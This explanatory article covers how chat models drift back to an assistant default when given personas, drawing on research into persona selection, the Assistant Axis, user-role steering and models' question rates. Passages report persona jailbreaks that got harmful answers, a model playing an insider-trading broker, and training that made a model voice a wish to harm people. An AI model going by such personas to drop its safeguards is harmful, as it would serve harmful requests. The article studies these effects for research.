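# Prompting a language model to keep a non-assistant persona: suppressing questions and staying in character over long conversations

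## Chat models, personas and the assistant default

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a developer has trained to hold a dialogue, normally as a helpful assistant. Whoever sets up the model can also tell it to speak as someone else, such as a friend, a pupil who is bad at fractions, a patient or a character in a novel. This assigned character, with its manner, knowledge and motives, is a persona. Chat models take on personas readily but tend to slip out of them, nearly always by explaining too much, offering unwanted help and ending their turns with a question. This manner, which a chat model adopts unless something keeps it in another, is the assistant default.

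### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on a huge body of text (books, news, code, web forums) until it is good at predicting what comes next in a document. The result is a base model, which has no fixed manner and continues whatever text it is given, whether a forum quarrel or half a recipe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting text well requires some model of people. Their example is a short story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, who secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm one. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

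A base model can already pass for a crude assistant. If its input looks like a transcript of a person talking to a helpful "Assistant", the most likely continuation is a helpful answer. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt that did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the real one. The second stage, post-training, makes the effect permanent by using dialogues to adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developer prefers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the target as exhaustive, well-structured replies without ambiguity or grammatical mistakes, which few people keep up over a whole conversation.

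According to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*, models with and without chat training all work by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one of many characters the model can write, one that post-training picks out and refines, though they are unsure how complete this account is. It easily explains why a chat model can play a flatmate, since the pretraining text contains plenty of them. It is harder to explain why the flatmate keeps turning back into an assistant.

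Developers have long treated the model and the assistant role as nearly the same thing. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, "model" and "assistant" are approximate synonyms. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 revision calls the model GPT instead and drops most of the style rules. Under the revision, the model should also work out what people want rather than follow their instructions word for word. A model told to play a flatmate ought therefore to stay in character and not end its replies with offers of help, even if the instructions don't forbid them. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

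### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, although on a screen it looks like an exchange between two parties who both remember it. Software joins a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", into what Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* calls "a single tokenizable string", with markers to show where each message starts and whose it is.

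OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models includes an example prompt. It starts with a system message that identifies the model as ChatGPT, a large language model, and gives the date. A message from the application's developer then tells the model to always answer in riddles, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. This format labels the reply "assistant" even when the model is playing another persona, such as a riddler or a tired flatmate.

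A persona usually goes in the system prompt, the general name for instructions that whoever sets up the model places before the conversation. Anthropic gives application builders a system field for these instructions, while OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls builders' instructions developer messages. A system prompt has more authority than ordinary messages. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules ranked fixed root rules highest, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user's request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A model that drops its persona to be more helpful is therefore usually not obeying a higher rule. The assistant's own earlier messages had no authority in this ranking, but they remain part of the text the model continues.

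Nothing else carries over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers building on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that each request must contain the full history, which the model processes afresh. (A beta feature stores the history on Anthropic's side, so a program sends only new messages, but the stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.) Programmers can edit the history freely, including by adding assistant messages that Claude never wrote. With recent models, they can also add a system message partway through, with the same authority as the opening one.

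A chat model playing a flatmate therefore has no memory of playing the part, only a text with a description of the flatmate at the top and some of the flatmate's lines below. The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. According to OpenAI's 2025 rules, ChatGPT cuts very long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not be aware of the cut. The cut could remove a persona described only in an early message.

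### The marks of the default

In a constructed example, someone types "boiler's gone again" late one evening. A chat model without a persona might reply: "I'm sorry to hear that! A boiler that keeps cutting out is really frustrating. The most common causes are low pressure (the gauge should usually read between 1 and 1.5 bar), a frozen condensate pipe and a faulty thermostat. As an AI I can't inspect it myself, but I can walk you through a reset. Would you like me to do that?" If the same model is told to be a tired flatmate and stays in character, it might reply, "course it has. cold shower then bed i guess".

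The constructed default reply has all the usual marks:

- an offer of help (the reset);
- a closing question, meaning a question or offer at the end that invites another turn;
- a long and orderly explanation, with the causes in a row;
- even politeness, whatever the hour or the other person's mood;
- unlimited knowledge, down to the pressure in bar;
- self-description as an AI.

Any one of these marks is weak evidence of a model, since human flatmates also ask questions and some of them know about boilers. A model is recognizable by how often the marks occur and how many occur together.

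The best counts come from work on user simulators, models that play the human side of a conversation, usually to test another system. Researchers can compare these simulated conversations with similar ones held by real people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) made this comparison for users dealing with AI agents. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, made it for mathematics tutoring, where the model had to play a confused student.

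| Measure | Simulated users | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 54.6 | 9.2 | *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* |
| Formality rate | 0.75 | 0.02 | *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* |
| Turns with politeness markers ("please", "thank you") | 39.2% | 19.9% | *Lost in Simulation* |
| Turns with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | *Lost in Simulation* |
| Student messages with a clarifying question | 75.1% | 37.1% | Jeong and colleagues |
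| Student messages that show a misunderstanding | 3.6% | 21.5% | Jeong and colleagues |

Of these differences, length is the least certain. In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated and real users wrote about equally many words per turn, so long-windedness seems to depend on the model, the prompt or the task. Politeness is a more consistent difference. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) traces it to a few stock openings such as "Could you", "I would like" and "May I ask", whereas real customers whose service had failed were blunt and often confrontational. Neatness can also mark a speaker as non-human. *TRACER* (2026) lists the reasons for that judgment in a Turing-style test of simulated customers. For models from the Gemini and Doubao families, the lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences was cited at rates of 93.8% to 98.8%, and overly tidy structure at 41.2% to 50.6%.

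The last row of the table concerns knowledge, and it is probably the most awkward one for anyone who wants a convincing student. Naous and colleagues tested the same weakness by having a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't give it, but prompted chat models playing the user did so in roughly 20% to 60% of 2,000 trials. GPT-4o, a strong assistant at the time, did so most often. All the chat models in that test date from 2024, so the rates may have fallen since, but the student in the table showed the same weakness on a 2026 model.

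Self-description is the least consistent sign of the assistant default. Marks and colleagues collected cases in which the assistant lapsed into speaking as if it were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A reply that never mentions being an AI is therefore weak evidence that the model is using a persona.

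### Who needs something other than an assistant

Builders of user simulators need non-assistant personas most urgently. A company with a customer-service bot cannot hire a thousand people to test every new version, so it has a second model play the customer. If that customer is as patient and clear as an assistant, the bot looks better than it is. Naous and colleagues measured the effect on coding and mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the user was UserLM-8b, a model they had trained on the human side of real chats.

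In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators. On their 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It came fairly close to people in how much information it gave per turn (86.6, against 97.9 for people) but was far off in style (45.1, against 87.4).

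Teachers and clinicians also use personas for training. A simulated pupil or patient needs to misunderstand, leave things out and get upset, as real ones can. Writers of fiction and games want characters who don't know the plot and can be rude. Companion services sell a personality that continues from day to day, and a sudden switch to an assistant's voice breaks that continuity. In experiments where judges try to tell people from machines, a machine that offers assistance in its first sentence is easily identified, and the experiment measures little else. The counts above come from simulated customers and students, so they may not apply to a companion that someone talks to for months.

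### Three tasks that look like one

A request to make a model "sound less like ChatGPT" can mean several things. The user may want the model to drop its default assistant style and sound like a person, but no particular person. They may want it to match a specific character, such as a flatmate who hates phone calls and has never touched the boiler. How closely the replies fit the assigned persona in knowledge, style and self-description is usually called persona fidelity. Or they may want the model to keep the character over time, so that it is still in character at the eightieth turn. Persona drift is a change over the conversation away from the persona the model started with. A model that drops the assistant style may still not match the character, and one that matches it at first may drift later.

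Jeong and colleagues have the clearest evidence that moving a model away from the assistant default can make it match its character less well. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state while it generates text, in this case from the assistant's point of view towards the user's. An LLM judge, a language model that scores replies against a written rubric, rated how closely the model's writing resembled that of real students on a five-point scale. When the prompt only told the model to play a confused student, steering raised the score from 2.10 to 2.33. When the prompt also included a profile of an individual student's writing style, the same steering moved the model further from the assistant but lowered its overall resemblance to that student from 3.49 to 3.20.

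Strong steering also exaggerated the student's traits. The steered student expressed doubt in 57.2% of messages, against 33.7% for real students, and made mistakes more than twice as often. A fuller description in the prompt helped much more than steering did. Adding profiles to an otherwise identical prompt raised overall resemblance from 2.57 to 3.43. Most of these results come from a single fairly small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other models.

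UserLM-8b is a similar case. It stayed in the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice traps, far more often than GPT-4o, but scored only 62.0 on the index of Zhou and colleagues, below prompted chat models such as GPT-5.1 (73.5). A model that is better at avoiding the assistant's role is evidently not always better at imitating a customer. Even a high score on that index would be weak evidence of how well a model plays any particular character, because the index's behavioural measures compare simulators as a group with people as a group. A simulator could in principle do well on them while playing the same average customer every time.

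Jeong and colleagues followed 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and measured how strongly the user direction was present inside the model at each turn. It weakened over the conversation under all four kinds of prompt they tried. Prompts with demographic facts about the user produced the highest average level but also a steeper decline. Because these measurements are of the model's internal state, the change a reader would notice in how well the text stays in character could be smaller or larger.

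A model can also play the wrong character consistently. Suppose a model prompted to play a tired flatmate is cheerful and well informed about condensate pipes from the first turn to the hundredth. A test that only compares late replies with early ones would pass it, because its replies don't drift.

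## Why a chat model falls back to the assistant

Marks and colleagues explain the assistant default with their "persona selection model". On this account, pretraining leaves a model with a probability distribution over characters, including helpful, rude and manipulative candidates for "the Assistant". Each post-training dialogue then acts as evidence, raising the probability of characters who would plausibly have given that reply and lowering the probability of those who would have answered differently. By the end, helpful and knowledgeable characters have most of the probability, and a model without other instructions responds as one of them.

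The account makes sense of some odd results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names probably lives in that century, so the training favoured nineteenth-century characters, and the model took on their other beliefs too. Training on insecure code can similarly make a model express a wish to harm people. The effect disappears if the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is not evidence of malice.

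A persona prompt is one more piece of evidence about which character the model should play, and it comes after post-training has already favored the assistant. Post-training still leaves a distribution over characters, which the text of a conversation can shift further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). In their account, after enough sample exchanges in which the Assistant complies with everything, a compliant Assistant becomes the most likely one.

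These papers don't discuss tired flatmates, but they support a prediction about them. The prompt "You are a tired flatmate" rules out a pirate but still allows an obliging flatmate who knows a lot about boilers, and post-training has made obliging characters very likely. A fuller description and some sample lines should rule out more. The flatmate's own replies also matter, because one helpful paragraph about the pressure gauge is evidence of a helpful character and should make another more likely.

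### An underspecified character

In the essay *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argued that the assistant began as a badly underspecified character. When developers first had a model write the lines of a helpful AI, its training data contained no such AI to imitate. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, a page of short forum posts, the system message and the training in helpfulness only lightly constrained the character. The rest came later, from text about chatbots in the training data of the next models.

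If this is right, a richly described character should displace the assistant fairly easily. For Sherlock Holmes, the model can draw on habits and opinions from many stories. A flatmate described in one line is as underspecified as the early assistant was, so the model has to invent nearly everything about them, and it most readily uses the manner that post-training reinforced. Both accounts therefore imply that more detail in the prompt should help. They differ on how firmly the default should hold. The persona selection model is compatible with a tight or loose distribution over personas, whereas nostalgebraist's argument requires a loose one.

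The argument is probably weaker for current models than for the first ones, because developers now write long descriptions of the character they want. Marks and colleagues see Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should be, as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for an AI assistant. But nostalgebraist (2026), in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, found the assistant less coherent in newer models. Older chat models seemed more templated and generic, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 varied more and changed direction abruptly. These are one reader's impressions, but if they hold up, results from older models may overstate how uniform the default persona is today.

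Selecting the right character may also not be enough. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered one of two tasks depending on a coin flip and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a script for harming people. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, Claude clearly favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about even odds.

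One proposed explanation is "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps in every character it plays. A flatmate character would then keep some of the Assistant's preferences even under a perfect prompt. The coin flips are only indirect evidence, since nobody had asked Claude to play a character.

### The Assistant Axis

Neither account locates the assistant inside a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (27B means 27 billion parameters). A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so one can ask whether characters have locations in that space.

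The procedure had five steps:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the questions as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.
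3. An LLM judge sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identified as an AI) and no role-play. A role stayed in the analysis if it had at least ten full or ten partial answers.
4. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of those answers, at a middle layer, produced a role vector. Some roles got two, one for full and one for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463.
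5. Principal component analysis then found the directions along which the role vectors differed most. Between 4 and 19 such components accounted for 70% of the variation.

The leading component measures resemblance to the assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The order of the roles is almost identical in the three models, with correlations above 0.92. If the full range of roles has length 1, the default assistant is only 0.03 from the end of this component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

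For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction that is nearly the same as this component. They took the default assistant's average activation, subtracted the average activation across all fully played roles, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

A tired flatmate is probably far from the assistant persona. In Llama, the five roles least similar to the default include the procrastinator and the fool, and the least similar traits include petty, sarcastic and flippant. When told to play a persona close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took on the job but kept the assistant's identity, for example by offering legal advice as a language model.

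#### Steering in each direction

Lu and colleagues used 50 of these close roles to test the effect of steering a model away from the assistant. They added the reversed axis to the activations at a middle layer and asked questions such as "Who are you?" All three models took on new identities more often. Qwen, playing an economist, said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered it said it was born in São Paulo. As a steered debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Llama took on human and non-human identities equally often, while Gemma took on non-human ones more often. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, which doesn't suit an ordinary persona such as a flatmate.

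Steering models towards the assistant made them resist other characters. The test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each assigning a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same kinds of question without a persona got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering lowered the success rate significantly. The steered models mostly engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless, rather than refusing. For example, a model told to play an eco-extremist recommended boycotts.

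The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the corresponding base models and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the completions featured more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Marks and colleagues consider this direct evidence for their account, because post-training appears to have selected a region that was already there. This may also be why a kindly counsellor persona is hard to keep separate from the assistant, which seems to have developed from similar characters.

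#### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues tested how the position changes during a conversation by having other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) play users in four kinds of conversation. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and gave the tested models no system prompt. The models stayed near the assistant's end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted far from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

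The content of the latest user message predicted the next reply's position on the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The history still matters indirectly, however, because the user's messages depend on the earlier conversation.

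| Messages that keep a model near the assistant | Messages that move it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a specific authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosure of emotional vulnerability |

#### Activation capping

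Steering pushes a model all the time, whether it needs the push or not. Lu and colleagues therefore devised activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. With h for the activation, v for the axis (taken here at length 1) and τ for the lowest acceptable value, the rule is:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along the axis. Suppose τ is 2. If h·v is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the rule adds 1.5 times v, which raises h·v to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same.

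They set τ close to the default assistant's average and applied the cap at several layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. Harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They also replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone badly, this time with the cap in place. In one of the original conversations, the user's family was worried, and Qwen had told the user they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

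#### Reading the result in reverse

Lu and colleagues want to keep the model in its assistant persona, and they call movement away from it persona drift. For someone who has prompted the model to play a flatmate, the unwanted drift is back towards the assistant. The left-hand column of the table above lists the messages most likely to cause it. Asking the flatmate how to reset the boiler is a practical how-to request, so it encourages this drift, while asking about the flatmate's awful week should cause less of it.

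This happened to an assigned persona in one of their conversations. The first message told Qwen to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading, which put Qwen's activation far from the assistant's range. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away. Requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually moved it back into the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. This is a single scenario with a persona that safety training opposes, so a harmless persona, such as a flatmate, might last longer.

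With capping, Qwen still accepted the broker's role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A capped model playing a flatmate would presumably keep the character's name but lose much of its manner. Replacing min with max in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling, which would in principle hold a model away from the assistant, but Lu and colleagues did not test a ceiling on personas. Their steering results are a reason for caution, because a model pushed far enough from the assistant may take on an oracle persona before it takes on the flatmate's.

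### A direction for the user

Jeong and colleagues derived a user role vector, which points from the assistant's perspective to the user's. They had Qwen 3.5 9B read a complete dialogue and write a paragraph reflecting on it, once as the user and once as the assistant. They didn't take activations from the actual messages because users ask and assistants answer, which would have mixed the role up with the content.

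The dialogues were 720 real conversations with chatbots, 30 from each of 24 topics. For each role, the model wrote three reflections from differently worded instructions, and an LLM judge discarded any that failed to represent the role. In one dialogue about congratulating a graduate, the user's reflection focused on recognising the graduate's hard work, while the assistant's focused on the user's need for a concrete template. The two reflections were equally polished, but that matters less than it might because the researchers recorded only the activation at the first token of each reflection, before the rest of the text was written.

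They then averaged the differences. Let u(d) be the activation for the user's reflection on dialogue d, a(d) the activation for the assistant's, and N the number of dialogues. The vector is:

v = (1/N) · Σ (u(d) − a(d))

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for a constructed example:

| Dialogue | u(d), as the user | a(d), as the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
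| A broken boiler | (6, 5) | (2, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Adding fractions | (1, 9) | (−1, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Average | | | (3, 4) |

The two dialogues are in different places because one is about a boiler and the other is about fractions. Each topic affects both reflections on its dialogue, so subtracting one reflection from the other largely removes the topic's effect. The average difference is the step from assistant to user, (3, 4).

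To steer, Jeong and colleagues add this direction to the activation h while the model generates text:

h′ = h + α · |h| · v/|v|

The bars stand for length, and α sets the length of the added step as a fraction of the activation's length. In the example, v has length 5, so v/|v| is (0.6, 0.8). If the model's current activation is (6, −8), which has length 10, then at α = 0.3 the formula adds a step of length 3, (1.8, 2.4), and the activation becomes (7.8, −5.6). Its component along the user direction, which they call user-role activation, rises from −2.8 to 0.2.

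#### What steering changed

In the simplest test, the model wrote an opening request for each of 100 tasks without being told to sound like a user. An LLM judge scored the requests from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and how gradually they gave out information. At layer 11, the average user-likeness score was 1.51 without steering and 3.76 with steering at α = 0.3. Steering in the reverse direction lowered it to 1.05. In further runs by Jeong and colleagues, the steered score was closer to 3.4. Thirty human raters also scored a smaller set of requests, and their average rose from 2.23 to 3.77 with steering.

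Strongly steered requests were short partly because they repeated the wording of the task, which explains part of the gain. A measure of this overlap rose from 0.295 at α = 0.1 to 0.625 at α = 0.3. Some of the assistant's polite phrasing also remained. The steered request for help with flat-pack furniture was brief and plain, but it ended, "Could you please guide me through the process?"

The same steering made the model more likely to predict that a user would abandon a conversation. Jeong and colleagues showed it real dialogues turn by turn and asked whether the user would stop at that point. It predicted a stop before the end in 48.4% of cases without steering and in 66.8% at α = 0.3. Its timing barely improved, with the right turn predicted in at most 5.9% of cases, and under the strongest steering it often predicted a stop at the very first turn. It also predicted more early exits from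 conversations where the user had got what they wanted. Steering apparently made the simulated user more impatient without making it better at predicting when a real user would stop.

Over a whole tutoring conversation, the gain was much smaller. With only a basic instruction to play a confused student, steering raised overall similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. All of the rise came from writing style. Similarity in how the simulated students worked through problems and responded to the tutor was 3.13 with and without steering. The effect looks real, because the 0.12 rise is larger than the variation between repeated judgments and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar rise, from 2.61 to 2.79. Changing the model helped more than steering. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.05 with the basic prompt alone.

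*An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, ranks training above steering, and steering above prompting, for their effect on a model's character. It says prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable". The tutoring scores go against ranking steering above prompting, at least for similarity to a particular student, since a profile in the prompt helped far more than steering did. A profile can specify how this student writes and where they go wrong, which a single average steering direction can't.

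#### Losing the individual

Strong steering lowered the match to profiles of students' writing styles, as described earlier, and to profiles of how students interact with a tutor. For the interaction profiles, weak steering at α = 0.1 raised overall similarity slightly, from 3.19 to 3.24, but α = 0.3 lowered it to 2.97.

To check the reason, Jeong and colleagues had a judge rank four versions of each conversation, one per steering strength, by how distinctly they showed a given feature of the student's profile. For features of writing style, the unsteered version came first most often (34.7%) and the most strongly steered version came last most often (38.4%). The figures for interaction style were nearly the same. Steering made most of the 28 features they examined less distinct, including punctuation, filler words and the way a student handles mistakes. This is to be expected, because averaging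 over 720 conversations to build the vector removes the differences between users along with the topic.

### How much a direction explains

User-role activation falls over a conversation, but the evidence doesn't yet show that this fall causes the model to drop its persona and return to the assistant.

Steering shows that adding the direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that ordinary persona prompts fail because the model has too little of it. A better test would be to replay a conversation in which the model slipped out of a flatmate persona, hold the activation at its early level, and see whether the model stayed in character. Lu and colleagues did something similar for the assistant persona when they replayed conversations with the activation capped, so their causal evidence is stronger. Neither study ran this test on an assigned everyday persona.

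Much of the variation in realism may have causes other than user-role activation. Across 3,150 unsteered tutoring conversations, Jeong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.426 between user-role activation and overall similarity to the real student, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation. Adjusting for reply length lowers the correlation to 0.314, or about 10% of the variation. The correlation with interaction style was weaker, at 0.195 before that adjustment. The conversations came from seven kinds of prompt, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the prompts.

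The decline over turns also has other possible explanations. A user's first message makes a request, while the tenth reacts to earlier answers, and the Assistant Axis results suggest that recent content matters a great deal. Models may also attend less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Either could lower user-role activation as a side effect.

Model size also limits this evidence. The evidence for the user role vector comes mainly from Qwen 3.5 9B. In partial checks on Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B, steering also made requests more user-like, but the best layers differed and both models sometimes broke down and repeated words at α = 0.3. The three models behind the Assistant Axis are larger, but they were not frontier models and ran without extended reasoning. The broad finding that the assistant has a recognizable place inside a model seems fairly safe because it appeared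 in three model families, but we can still only guess how strongly that place pulls on a persona in the strongest current models.

Distance from the assistant is also a poor guide to which persona the model has adopted. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from it on the Assistant Axis, but Lu and colleagues got more harmful answers after the model had played the demon. User-role activation has a similar limitation. Prompts with a detailed profile of a user's writing produced lower activation on average (−1.80) than prompts with only the user's goal (−1.69). One such profile described a person who writes politely and formally, with correct punctuation and numbered lists. A model that imitates this person well will score like an assistant even though it is still in character.

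## How often chat models ask questions, and why

The assistant's reply about the boiler ended with "Would you like me to do that?" A real flatmate might also have asked a question, such as whether the landlord knew. A persona prompt therefore has to specify which kinds of question the model asks, as well as how many. Studies of models' questions seem to contradict each other unless the reader distinguishes between these kinds.

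### Four kinds of question

Each of these constructed questions could come up in a chat between flatmates:

| Kind | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | "Want me to talk you through a reset?" | Invites another turn after the reply has done its work |
| Reciprocal | "long day. you?" | Hands the topic back to the person who raised it |
| Follow-up | "did it go while you were in the shower?" | Asks for more about something already understood |
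| Clarifying | "gone as in cold, or gone as in leaking?" | Settles what the other person meant |

The closing question is named for its position and the others for their purpose, so a closing question can also be one of the other kinds. For example, "grim. did it go while you were in the shower?" is a follow-up question that comes last. The assistant's typical closing question is easier to spot because it offers help and could end almost any reply.

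Follow-up and clarifying questions are harder to tell apart. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from real conversations. A student of English said that being leader of the class was like being the president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" This is a clarifying question, because it checks what the student meant. In an emotional support chat, someone leaving for a new job said that friends at work were upset about it, and the supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new position. This is a follow-up question, because the supporter had understood and wanted to hear more. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarifying one, because "O.K." signals that the speaker has already understood.

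GPT-4 scored 0.40 at detecting clarifying questions and 0.70 at detecting follow-ups (1 is perfect) when it had only a description of the categories. With some labelled examples in the prompt, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.91. Any count of question types that relies on a model's labels therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the labelling.

Counting question marks is more reliable but misses some of what matters. *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) collected 150 small-talk conversations between volunteers and three chat models. One reply ended by telling the volunteer to feel free to ask if there was "anything else I can help you with". This invited another turn without a question mark, but it gave the volunteer nothing to respond to, and they weren't sure how to carry on without forcing it. Another reply asked a piano learner why they had started,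 whether a particular moment had inspired them, what they had found difficult and which song was their favourite, and that volunteer found the conversation hard to follow.

Programs used questions to keep people talking long before language models. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, played a psychotherapist by applying rules that turned the user's words into a reply. One of its rules produced "CAN YOU ELABORATE ON THAT", which suits almost any statement and requires no understanding of it. The character helped because people expect a therapist to ask a lot and reveal little, though they would find the same behavior exhausting in a flatmate.

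### How often people ask

The nearest thing to a human baseline for a persona comes from PersonaChat, a collection of text chats in which pairs of crowdworkers got to know each other while playing a few assigned traits, such as being left-handed. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) reports that 28.8% of the human messages contained a question, compared with 50.0% of messages from the researchers' own chatbot before they adjusted its question rate.

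To compare people and a model more closely, Shaikh and colleagues took conversations in which one person was an expert of some kind. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of the expert's messages, given the conversation up to that point.

| Setting | Kind of question | People | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting acquainted | All | 28.8% | 50.0% | See and colleagues |
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | Shaikh and colleagues |
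| Emotional support | Clarifying | 3.1% | 0.0% | Shaikh and colleagues |
| Teaching English | Follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% | Shaikh and colleagues |
| Teaching English | Clarifying | 3.8% | 0.6% | Shaikh and colleagues |
| Asking for donations | Follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% | Shaikh and colleagues |
| Asking for donations | Clarifying | 0.3% | 0.0% | Shaikh and colleagues |

The models in the table are old, so its fourth column is out of date. The human column is more useful, though the rates vary by setting. Supporters ask follow-up questions more than twice as often as teachers and more than three times as often as people collecting for charity. Clarifying questions are rare in every setting. None of the settings involves flatmates talking in a shared kitchen. Flatmates already know most of what a stranger would ask, so their rate is probably below 28.8%.

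Even at a rate of 28.8%, five messages in a row would all contain a question only about once in 500 times if each message were independent of the last. Real questions cluster, so such runs are more common than that, but a persona that ends five replies in a row with a question will still stand out, even if each question is a good one.

A chatbot can ask many questions and still rarely follow up on the answers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) examined a chatbot that interviewed people, a role in which constant questions are appropriate. Its figures imply that just over half of the bot's turns contained a question, but only 4.9% of all turns pressed the participant to go deeper into a point. Acknowledgements and restatements made up 34.1%. The bot's instructions told it to ask one question at a time, yet 28.7% of the turns with a question contained two or more, and participants often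 answered only the first.

### Varying the rate

See and colleagues tested whether chatbots of the time asked the right number of questions. They trained a small model on PersonaChat with a control setting, z, from 0 to 10. For each setting, they selected training examples so that z/10 of the replies contained a question mark, and the model learned to match that rate. At z = 3, for example, about 30% of its replies should contain a question, but the setting doesn't determine which ones. The method produced rates from 1.4% to 97.7%.

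See and colleagues also tried making question words more or less likely while the model wrote, which worked less well. Discouraging "how" could also block "I'm learning how to knit", and encouraging question words could produce "Who? When? How?" A penalty on repeated word pairs, meant to stop the chatbot repeating itself, reduced the share of messages containing a question to 79.7% at the top setting, because so many questions contain "do you" or "what is". When they relaxed the penalty for one version, that version asked a question in 99.5% of its messages.

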